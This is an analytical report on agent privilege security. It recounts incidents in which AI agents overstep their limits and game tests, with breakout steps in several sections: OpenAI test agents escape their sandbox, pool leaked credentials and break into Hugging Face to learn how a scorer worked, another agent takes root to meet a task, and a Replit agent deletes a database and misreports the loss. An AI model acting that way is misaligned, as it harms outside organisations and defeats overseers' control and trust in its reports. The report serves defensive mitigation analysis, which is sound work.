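They found one on 8 July, in the rebuilt package service. Agents could post to the new board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by an independent team of two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

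On 9 July one agent gained root access on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and another did the same that night. Root access gave each agent control of its host machine but not of the network. When the second agent tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through the package service, which those controls allowed it to use.

Internet access let the agents use credentials that other people had exposed. On 9 July they found a leaked credential for a user's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store data and tools. They also gained root inside a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running as a public application with no login, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. Modal's own platform was not compromised. *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across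 Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), an article on the security news site The Hacker News, gives OpenAI's count of four outside accounts on four services. In two of the accounts, the agents only read data and did not use the accounts to attack Hugging Face.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they had write access, and posted them on the message board. Any agent that read the board could then upload files to Hugging Face as one of those users. Spera's result about pooled capabilities fits this situation well, since the privileges that mattered were those all the agents held together. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent, for instance, used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

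### Inside Hugging Face

The agents' base at Modal had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal systems, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The agents got in by uploading datasets on 11 July that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face's production servers process user uploads. The users' keys carried no rights over production, but they let the agents upload data to servers that had those rights. The keys therefore gave the agents much more access than their stated permissions, just as a write token does when it can trigger a build pipeline.

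The first upload made a server disclose credentials for the production environment. Later uploads let agents run commands, eventually on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets). An agent then gained root access on at least one node (a machine that runs many containers), which gave it access to other programs' secrets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then collected credentials for the cloud and for clusters (groups of machines managed together), and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

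One of those credentials, which belonged to a shared connector for managing clusters, gave far more access than it should have. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the connector's account had administrator rights in several clusters because of an old configuration error. noze judges that this one line of configuration was more useful to the agents at that moment than all the previously unknown software flaws they had found. OpenAI's more restrained account describes about 54 destinations that the agents could list, and "administrator-equivalent, read-only" access to a cluster. The two accounts differ on how much the credential permitted, but in both it linked systems that a reviewer would probably have assessed separately.

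Narrower credentials limited what one GPT-5.6 Sol agent could access. The agent obtained temporary credentials for a single production node, which let it read information about that node and the worker running there, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

Early on 12 July, an agent created a privileged container in a connected cluster, with the host's file system mounted inside it. This also gave the agent control of the host, including anything other programs stored there. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one worker, the agents had administrator or host access in several clusters.

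The agents also obtained a key to Hugging Face's private network and enrolled their outside base in it. Hugging Face had restricted its source code to that network as well as relying on the code host's own permission checks, and the key let the agents past the network restriction. They downloaded four private repositories. They also proposed a code change for review in a private repository, which triggered an automated pipeline. The proposal was closed without being merged, and nothing reached a release. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean.

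The agents did much less harm than their access allowed. By 12 July they held credentials for production databases, the company's messaging system, its cloud accounts and dozens of outside services. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports, citing the company's findings, that the only customer content they reached at Hugging Face was a set of ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A hijacker with the same credentials might have tried to, so the limited damage is a poor guide to the worst case.

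### A second break-in at OpenAI

On 19 July, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face, agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. The incident shows how quickly agents can get past security barriers on machines they can reach. The agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to get root on the machine that hosted a package service. They then gained administrator rights in a cluster and created a privileged container. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also set up public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

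The same day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone could read. The material let them create a new administrator credential whenever they needed one, so revoking the old credentials had not been enough.

An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the test. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the storage account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. Until then, neither company had known that they were investigating the same event.

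### One package service, several privileges

An inventory entry for the package service might have read "installs software". The table compares what the service offered with the six privileges.

| What the package service offered | Closest privilege | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Software to install | Full toolchain | Programs that the container lacked |
| Storage that every agent could write to | Write tokens | A message board, and a place to share tools and credentials |
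| Its own internet connection | Open egress | An indirect route out of a network with no direct one |
| Administrator credentials, once agents had obtained them | Live keys and root access | New accounts, and commands run on the service itself |
| Stored copies of container images | Write tokens | A chance to run code in containers that loaded those copies |

The last row describes an attempt inside OpenAI. The agents replaced a trusted image with their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other run loaded the replacement.

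Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was an ordinary design failure. OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but then gave them all a shared component with network access. Many of the agents used the same credential, so the package service could not tell them apart. He compares OpenAI's sandbox unfavourably with those in web browsers, whose designers assume that an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox.

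His argument explains the message board, which required no flaw. It explains the route out less fully, because agents had to find flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Configuration may have contributed there too. The Hacker News reports JFrog's statement that the flaws it patched could be combined into a critical attack only if a setting for anonymous access was on. The setting is off by default, but OpenAI's timeline mentions anonymous access to the rebuilt service, which suggests that OpenAI had turned it on.

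### Which single removal would have stopped it

None of the investigators reran the events with one privilege missing, so any answer is an inference from their reports. The intrusion needed three things:

intrusion = a route to the internet AND a way to upload data AND production credentials that the uploaded data could expose

Removing something works only if the agents had no substitute for it. The table gives the likely effect of each removal.

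| Removed | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shared credential | Would not have stopped it | OpenAI removed it on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. |
| Root on the parent virtual machine | Probably would not have stopped it | Agents had reached the internet the day before any of them gained this access. |
| The package service's internet connection | Probably would have stopped it | It was the agents' principal route out. |
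| The 14 exposed keys | Uncertain | Agents had found other exposed keys in May, and anyone can open a Hugging Face account. |
| Production credentials on Hugging Face's workers | Would have limited the harm | Agents could still have run code on a worker, but would have had less to take from it. |

The package service's internet connection is therefore the best candidate. OpenAI could have loaded approved packages in advance and disconnected the service. The main doubt is whether the agents in the July tests could have used the web cache that gave some agents another route in May.

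The evidence about the shared credential is the strongest in the table because OpenAI removed the credential, but removing it earlier might have had a different effect. The research model behind most of the intrusion was in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of collaborating through improvised channels. By July the agents may have been looking for a substitute.

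Cutting the connection would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI. Agents had already taken over the package service in June and could have kept tampering with software that other runs relied on. In the calculation for the maintenance agent, most combinations of privileges likewise remained open after the operator closed egress.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Within hours of starting the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. On this account, they broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

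Wijk and colleagues had better evidence about motive because they could study about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had only a log of about 17,600 actions. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published version. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

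The credentials allowed the same actions whatever the agents' motive, but the motive affects which other measures might have helped. If the agents cheated because their tasks were impossible, repairing the test would have made an attack less likely, regardless of their privileges.

The intrusion counts as unauthorised initiative because no outsider directed it. But many agents joined only after reading what other agents had posted, and OpenAI lists these messages among the causes. For agents that arrived late, the posts on the board worked much like prompt injection, with another agent in the attacker's place. An analyst who trusts text from other agents would miss this route.

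### Error: deleted databases

Much simpler combinations have also caused harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. He reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

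The agent needed only one dangerous privilege, a working connection to the production database. Lemkin's instruction could protect the database only if the model obeyed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. With that separation, the same mistaken command would have affected a test copy instead.

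This case differs from the one at PocketOS mainly in recovery, because the PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database. GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken deletion of three virtual machines falls between the two, since the user may have lost unsaved work. In each case, the agent had permission to delete things that its task did not involve. Lemkin's experience also suggests that an operator should check the extent of a loss independently, because the agent that caused it may misreport it.

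### Hijacking: the Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan warned that a hostile report could lead to control over Cline's releases, because the agent's environment shared a build cache with the pipeline that published them. In the notation used earlier for indirect egress, the route was:

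bug report → sorting agent → build cache → release pipeline → users' computers

The agent labeled bug reports and had no publishing token, but the cache connected it to the release pipeline, which had one. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's permissions would have missed that connection.

Cline removed the agent after Khan's warning but did not revoke every exposed token in time. On 17 February someone used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent platform, on users' machines. Users downloaded this version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. The token was probably stolen by the route Khan had warned about. OpenClaw is not itself malicious, so the harm was modest, but whoever held the token could have sent the same users far more harmful software.

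The case also shows that a leaked token can remain usable after the weakness that exposed it is fixed. Removing the agent prevented anyone else from getting the token that way, but anyone who already had it could still use it.

### Ordinary work with spare privileges

Some agents use excess privileges because a task is awkward without them. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a local test site with a particular "updated" time. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access to the machine, and changed the time.

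The agent did what the task asked, with no attacker involved, and the training process rewarded it. Nothing valuable was at stake on that machine, but the same steps on a company's server could have falsified a business record. The browser happened to have root access, though nobody had decided that setting a time should require it. This made the access ambient authority of the kind that Miller and colleagues described.

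OpenAI found that this out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Agents did it especially often when a tool they expected was missing or broken. Withholding a tool may therefore encourage an agent to look for another way to do the job, so an operator who removes one privilege should also check what the agent could use instead.

### A wrong inventory: Anthropic's tests

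An operator can also be mistaken about where an agent is connected. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. *Every credential was a read*, by Delinea, which sells access controls, reports that the models used techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest test to April and reports that a malicious software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

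A test of attacking skills is acceptable only if the targets are part of the test. The models were doing the kind of work the tests called for, so instructions and good intentions would have done little to protect outsiders. The network should have limited the models to the intended targets, but its configuration did not do so. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

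The weak passwords also matter for the inventory, because an agent with open egress could get into any account whose password it can guess and use any credential it finds exposed online.

### What the published cases leave out

These incidents are a biased sample. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and decides to disclose it. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old tests after the attack on Hugging Face. In its review, OpenAI found a few other outside accounts that its agents had used in unrelated tests. Companies that keep fewer logs may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

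Tests by AI developers are probably over-represented, because those companies record what their agents do and face pressure to explain it. Such tests also use unusually capable models with some safeguards switched off. Unpublicised leaks from ordinary businesses are less likely to be included, as are the many times an agent with excessive privileges does nothing wrong. The cases can prove that a combination of privileges is dangerous in practice, but they can't show how often it leads to harm.

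| Case | Threat source | Privileges involved | Harm | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Own initiative, spread by other agents' messages | Toolchain, shared write access, indirect egress, exposed keys, then root and a privileged container | Code run on 41 production workers, credentials taken and four private repositories copied | A package service without an internet connection |
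| OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | Own initiative | Root on a host, administrator credentials and a privileged container | 956 secrets read and internal systems possibly exposed | Monitoring and secrets kept out of the agents' reach |
| Replit, July 2025 | Error | Live access to a production database | Database deleted, later recovered | A separate database for development |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Error or own initiative | Permission to delete machines outside the task | Three wrong machines deleted, with possible loss of work | Permissions limited to the named machines |
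| Cline, February 2026 | Probably hijacking through a bug report | A shell, and a build cache shared with a pipeline that could publish | About 4,000 downloads of a tampered release | Separate caches for the agent and the release pipeline |
| Timestamp task in training | Own initiative | Root access through a browser | None outside the training environment | A browser without root |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Unclear | Network access to real systems and weak passwords | Three organisations breached | A network limited to the test's own targets |

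## Mitigations and which combinations they break

These incidents lacked barriers such as permissions limited to named machines, a browser without root and a package service with no internet connection. More generally, an operator can remove a privilege, narrow it, divide the work so that no agent holds a whole dangerous combination, put something between the agent and the resource, or prepare to repair the damage. Monitoring supports all of these, but it prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it in time to stop the agent.

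The maintenance agent's model contains ten minimal dangerous combinations of root (R), write tokens (W), open egress (E), live keys (K), the privileged container (P) and the toolchain (T):

- destruction of production data: K, RP
- disclosure of customer data: KE, KW, RPE, RPW
- a tampered release: WT, RPT
- copies of the agent elsewhere: ETK, ETRP

### Removal

An agent can't misuse a privilege it doesn't have, whatever its motive. Running the maintenance agent under an ordinary account, or without the privileged setting, breaks all five combinations that contain RP. Removing the live key breaks the four that contain K. But either change alone leaves all four outcomes possible. Closing egress and removing the toolchain are the only single changes that rule out an outcome, and removing the toolchain works only if the agent can't use the host's compilers.

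Removing privileges sometimes causes little disruption. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. An operator can look for unused permissions in the logs and withdraw them, though three months of logs won't show a permission that the agent needs once a year. Dropping root is more disruptive because the agent can no longer install system software during a task, so someone has to put it in the container image beforehand.

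Removing a privilege fails if the agent can regain it another way. For example, dropping a container's privileged setting changes little if the operator leaves the container manager's socket in place. An agent may also look for a substitute when an expected tool is missing, as OpenAI's agents did in training.

### Narrowing

Narrowing reduces what a privilege covers without removing it, so the effect depends on what the operator cuts. If the maintenance agent's key can still read customer records but can't delete anything, K no longer allows destruction, but KE, KW and ETK remain. Limiting the key to build logs breaks all four combinations if the logs contain no other credentials.

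A token narrow enough to prevent an attack may be too narrow for the user's next task. Parkinson and colleagues return to the agent that published its user's private code after reading hostile instructions. A token that could only read one repository would have prevented this. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and then to work in another repository. Someone must either issue a new token each time or give the agent a broad one.

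GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories. The short lifetime mainly limits the use of stolen copies, so it breaks none of the ten combinations.

Restricting egress to a list of permitted destinations breaks KE, RPE, ETK and ETRP if no service on the list passes data on to outsiders. The maintenance agent still needs access to the code host, so KW and RPW remain. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that a strict list stops an agent from researching a problem or trying a new service, and that every integration adds maintenance. He suggests a less burdensome control that records which service each secret normally goes to and blocks the secret if it goes anywhere else. Software could treat the first destination it observes for each secret as the normal one, but this fails if the first use is the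 theft. The control also protects only known secrets, not customer records.

An operator can also limit an agent to the authority of whoever asked for the work. Goel recommends using *on-behalf-of* tokens to do this. With such a token, a company-wide assistant could no longer show code to an employee who isn't allowed to read it.

An on-behalf-of token doesn't prevent hijacking, because it covers only who delegated the authority. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug and the bug report contains hostile instructions, the agent follows them with the engineer's authority. Surapani and colleagues argue that each time an agent calls a tool, the system should separately check who delegated the authority and where the content behind the action came from. An agent that works overnight may also have no requesting user, so its operator has to choose an identity for it. Choosing a senior engineer's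 identity would bring back the excess authority that the token was meant to remove.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed a way to let an agent's authority grow and shrink as its tasks change. A separate program, the issuer, controls every credential:

1. The agent starts with a *baseline*, a small set of permissions that it always holds.
2. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the most it may request without a change of policy. The organisation's security team sets a *ceiling*, a list of operations and combinations that it may never hold.
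3. When the agent requests more authority, the issuer first checks the ceiling. It counts everything the session has held so far, including permissions the agent has given back, because the agent may still remember what it read.
4. The issuer then sets a price per minute and charges it to a *budget* that refills slowly. If the budget can't cover a request, the issuer asks the owner.
5. Each permission is a lease. The agent loses it when the lease expires, when the agent returns it early or when the budget runs out.
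6. If the agent keeps needing the same permission, the issuer's records prompt the owner to consider adding it to the baseline.

The price is

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where w is the power of each extra permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

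s = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

Suppose the ceiling forbids an agent from having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two at once. Then s is 1.5 when the agent has one property and 3 when it has two, and the issuer never grants the third.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a coding agent whose budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. To fix a failing build, the agent reads the code for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both permissions, using 93 units in total. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

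In a second example, a hostile bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories, one per minute, while the price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The issuer refuses its attempt to publish. When the budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, the agent loses access to all eight. A later attempt to publish also fails because the session has already read private code.

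Nobody has yet tested the design on real agents. The examples come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour visible, and Parkinson and colleagues say that it isn't an empirical result. In the first example, they assume that the agent responds to prices. As evidence of the problem they want to solve, they cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

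The budget sets a firm limit on authority multiplied by time:

authority held over a period ≤ starting budget + refills + extra credit approved by the owner

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a lease limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. The maintenance agent could likewise delete the database in the first minute of a lease. The ceiling, which stopped the publication in the simulated attack, therefore matters more in a worst-case analysis. An analyst could use the ten minimal dangerous combinations as the ceiling, which would forbid the present live key altogether.

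The guarantees also hold only if all authority comes through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption, and it would not hold for an agent that can pick up exposed keys on the internet. A hijacked agent could also use up the whole budget and block legitimate work.

### Separation

An operator can also keep every privilege but divide the work so that no agent or session holds a whole combination. The maintenance agent could be split into one agent that prepares fixes with root, egress and the toolchain, and another that submits them with only the write token. Neither set of privileges allows an outcome in the model, so the split breaks WT. Separation can't break K, because the key alone would let whichever agent received it destroy the database.

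The split fails if the submitting agent accepts whatever the other one produces, or if shared memory or storage reconnects the parts, as OpenAI's package service did. McKerchar distinguishes four levels by how far hostile text can spread: within one session, into memory that later sessions load, directly into another agent's input, or into storage that many agents read. An operator can inspect text at each crossing, but McKerchar acknowledges that this may not contain it.

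Starting a new session isn't enough if it reads the same private data and untrusted text. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make sub-agents inherit the properties of the session that created them. They still assume that memory and caches disappear when a session ends, and their design can't track data passed to an unrelated agent.

Removing every shared service may not be enough against very capable agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that when the company told its own agents to attack its containment, the weaknesses they found included communication across isolated tasks.

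Separating privileges hinders work most when a task needs them together. Moving private code into a public repository, for instance, would require either an exception from the owner or a trusted step that cleans the code before another session publishes it. A hand-off that carries only yes-or-no answers is safer, but it limits the tasks the agents can do together.

### Mediation

A mediator stands between the agent and the resource. It may be a program, another model or a person.

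A *credential broker* uses a key on the agent's behalf without showing the key to the agent. The agent asks for an operation by name, such as listing failed builds, and a separate process fetches the key, makes the request and returns the result. ClawLess's "Visible" permission has the same purpose, but Lu and colleagues don't describe the component that would add the credential to a request, so an operator would need a broker as well. They also report no tests of ClawLess.

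A broker that only hides the key prevents its theft but not its misuse, so it breaks none of the ten combinations. It doesn't prevent theft either if the agent can choose where the broker sends the key.

McKerchar recommends a stricter design, *sealed tools*, for a company's three to five most sensitive services. The broker fixes the address and format of each request, and the agent only picks a tool and fills in a few values. Sealed tools that can't delete data or read customer records break K, KE, KW and ETK. A tool that accepted any database query wouldn't really be sealed. Someone has to define each operation in advance, so the agent can no longer improvise. McKerchar also found no single project that provides the whole design.

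Branch protection, which limits the agent to proposing changes, breaks WT as long as the pipelines that test those changes hold no publishing credentials. It doesn't break KW or RPW, because a proposal to a public repository is visible as soon as the agent opens it, and rejecting it later doesn't prevent the disclosure. McKerchar would extend the method to the agent's own permissions, so that the agent could propose a new tool but only a person could enable it. Human review may take hours.

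Human approval suits irreversible acts such as deleting a database or publishing a release. The main worry is *approval fatigue*, where people stop reading requests because they get so many. The vendor's figure of 93% approval doesn't measure how often users were wrong to approve, since most of the requests may have been harmless. McKerchar expects people who see 50 requests a day to start clicking through them, though he offers no measurements. Parkinson and colleagues list the rate at which owners approve malicious requests as a question for future studies.

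Fewer and clearer approval requests should help. McKerchar proposes approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare, irreversible ones. In the attack simulated by Parkinson and colleagues, the issuer combined the hijacked agent's remaining requests, so the owner saw one request for 22 private repositories during a task that only involved summarising bug reports. They also advise writing the explanation of each request from the issuer's records, because a hijacked agent could describe its own request misleadingly. Approval should come from a device the agent can't operate.

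A second model can review actions without waiting for a person. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record examined from the Hugging Face intrusion. Because this control depends on a model's judgement, it doesn't count as a barrier in a worst-case analysis. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, instead uses a fixed policy to decide which of the model's proposed actions to run. McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent platform has adopted CaMeL.

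### Recovery

Recovery measures can make some harm temporary, but they don't stop an agent from acting. In the maintenance agent's threat model, the database counts as destroyed only if the backups are gone too. If neither the agent's key nor any key on the build server can alter the backups, the combinations K and RP no longer allow destruction. The other eight combinations are unaffected.

ClawLess has an *Append* permission, which lets a program add data without overwriting existing data. A backup service with only this permission could store new copies but couldn't damage old ones. The company would still lose any changes made since the last backup. It should also keep some older copies, since an agent's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and regularly check that it can restore them.

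Changing keys after an incident ends any access the agent might have kept. The operator has to replace keys that can create other keys, along with any cached copies, because such keys or copies left in place let agents back into OpenAI's package service on 19 July. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, reinstalled the affected machines, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage.

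An operator can also rebuild the environment routinely. If the maintenance agent starts each night in a fresh container, nothing left in the old container can help or mislead it. But the agent loses useful notes and downloaded packages, so it works more slowly. Operators who keep a shared cache to save time give up part of the protection.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 report describes a new design for its research systems that combines several of these methods. High-risk or untrusted code must now run in virtual machines, which The Stack describes as stripped-down. Two independent layers of controls restrict that code's network access, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. OpenAI also barred high-risk code from reaching the internet through intermediate services, and removed the package service from the platform that runs its research containers.

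Another change prevents workloads, and any services they compromise, from altering their own network boundaries or opening new routes out. If the maintenance agent's operator enforced network limits outside the build server, an agent that took over the server couldn't use it to open a new route out.

The new design didn't close every route. On 20 September a research model reached the internet through a misconfigured service that looks up network addresses. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI responded by adding blocks in two independent layers and restricting lookups to approved addresses. Having two layers adds protection only on routes that both layers cover.

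In October, OpenAI announced that it trains its most advanced models, and runs most evaluations, without live internet access, so agents browse stored copies of web pages. Some outside connections remain because they are needed to run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, some escaped from their virtual machines, and OpenAI contributed security fixes to projects including the Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata Containers. Lu and colleagues had rated the gVisor and Kata Containers designs "high" for security. Outside evaluators say they haven't verified all of OpenAI's fixes, Diario TI reports.

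OpenAI says that meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company slowed scaling, paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. TechCentral.ie adds that OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks after the September incident.

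Before the October announcement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's solution is less drastic because it keeps some connections. A company running a maintenance agent may find offline work easier, since bug fixing often needs a predictable set of packages that the company can download beforehand.

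### Goel's trade-off ratings

Goel compares six strategies by security, autonomy, usability and latency (delay). High ratings are good in every column except the last.

| Strategy | Security | Autonomy | Usability | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Sandboxing | High | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Policy checks on tools | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
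| Output filtering | Low to medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Input validation | Low to medium | High | High | Low |
| Scoped tokens | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |

Goel calls the ratings qualitative and dependent on context, and his experiment contradicts one of them. He rates input validation as low-latency, but the content filter he tested slowed the agent far more than any other defence. The policy check shortened the runs by about three and a half minutes because the agent tried fewer tools. He did not test human approval.

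A single security rating also hides which risk a strategy reduces. Goel rates sandboxing "high", but the maintenance agent could use its cloud key just as freely from inside a sandbox. He rates scoped tokens slightly lower, although this agent needs a narrower key. The "high" rating for human approval is justified only if people read the requests, and Goel warns about approval fatigue. The table has no row for removing secrets from the environment, which eliminated unsafe runs in his experiment and added only about 23 seconds. The table can help an operator predict complaints about delay or lost autonomy, but not determine whether a dangerous combination remains.

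### Matching mitigations to privileges

The table applies the main mitigations to the maintenance agent. Each entry in the third column assumes that the condition beside it holds.

| Mitigation | Privileges it acts on | Combinations it breaks | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account, or a container without the privileged setting | R or P | RP, RPE, RPW, RPT, ETRP | The agent has no other route to the host |
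| A few fixed tools | T | WT, RPT, ETK, ETRP | The agent can't use the host's compilers |
| A key that opens only build logs, or equally narrow sealed tools | K | K, KE, KW, ETK | The logs contain no other credentials |
| A list of permitted destinations | E | KE, RPE, ETK, ETRP | No permitted service passes data on |
| Separate agents for preparing and submitting changes | W and T | WT | Someone or something checks the hand-off |
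| A broker that only hides the key | K | None, but prevents theft of the key | The agent can't choose where the key goes |
| Proposals instead of direct writes | W | WT | Pipelines that test proposals can't publish |
| Human approval for deletions and releases | K and W | K, WT | The approver reads each request |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | K, R and P | K, RP | No key on the host can alter them |
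| New keys and a rebuilt environment | K, R, P and W | None, but ends access the agent has kept | No old credentials survive in caches |
| Elastic least privilege, with the ten combinations as its ceiling | All six | All ten | Every route to authority passes through the issuer |

Dropping the privileged setting, limiting the key to build logs and replacing direct writes with proposals can together break all ten combinations. The agent would keep its toolchain, open egress and root inside its container, so it could still investigate bugs and prepare fixes overnight. If the container's isolation then failed, all four outcomes would become possible again, because another program on the build server holds a production key. If that key were moved to a different machine, a tampered release would be the only one of the four still possible after such a failure.

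## Ranking the scenarios and choosing what to fix first

Three changes would eliminate all ten of the maintenance agent's dangerous privilege combinations, but the company may have time to make only one or two of those changes this month. The security team has to decide which harms to prevent first, although nobody knows how likely any of them is.

### Severity, barriers and cost

Without probabilities, a team can still rank its scenarios by asking three questions in a fixed order:

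1. How severe is the outcome, and can anyone reverse it?
2. How many independent barriers remain?
3. How much would it cost to break the combination?

Each question only settles ties left by the one before it. Severity comes first because the team can judge it from facts it already has, such as how many customers install the company's software. Reversibility belongs with severity because a company that can restore its data can recover from the damage. The number of barriers is a rough substitute for likelihood. The difficulty of the fix comes last so that an easy fix for a minor problem doesn't delay a harder fix for a serious one.

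The table gives an invented cost for removing each of the agent's privileges, in units of $10,000 a year.

| Privilege | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|
| Root access (R) | 2 |
| Write tokens (W) | 5 |
| Open egress (E) | 4 |
| Live keys (K) | 3 |
| Privileged container (P) | 1 |
| Full toolchain (T) | 8 |

These figures cover engineers' time and the useful work the agent can no longer do. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022), which studies an industrial control system, similarly counts the money spent on a security control and the inconvenience it causes.

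At these prices, the company can rule out disclosure for 4, by removing K and P, and tampered releases for 6, by removing P and W. No working barrier currently prevents either outcome. The company should prevent disclosure first if it considers the two equally severe, because that costs less, but should start with tampered releases if it considers them worse. Copies of the agent elsewhere would still need access to a model, so if the model's supplier vets new accounts carefully, that outcome has one barrier and ranks below an equally severe outcome with none.

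A team that works through outcomes strictly in order of severity could spend months on one while leaving open a slightly less severe one that would take an hour to fix. Sorting outcomes into a few broad bands of severity avoids most of this problem, and a team can make trivial fixes at once whatever their rank. The number of barriers can also mislead, because a weak barrier counts as much as a strong one and several barriers may fail together.

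### Barriers that fail together

Engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in their university slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that such failures can defeat the purpose of having a spare. The nuclear industry has led the study of these failures since the 1970s, because a reactor's safety depends on its backup pumps and generators not failing together.

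The simplest way to estimate the effect is the *beta-factor model*. Let q be the chance that one barrier fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the barriers. For two barriers,

chance that both fail = ((1 − β)q)² + βq

Suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent (β = 0), both barriers fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures share a cause (β = 0.1), the probability that both fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times as high. A third barrier of the same kind would lower it only to 0.10%, because the shared cause defeats all three.

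The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes in a handbook for its risk analysts that this model suits cases with little data on shared failures. The NRC's own plant models use a more detailed method that estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. Nobody has published comparable data for the controls around AI agents, so the "tenth" in the example is only an illustration.

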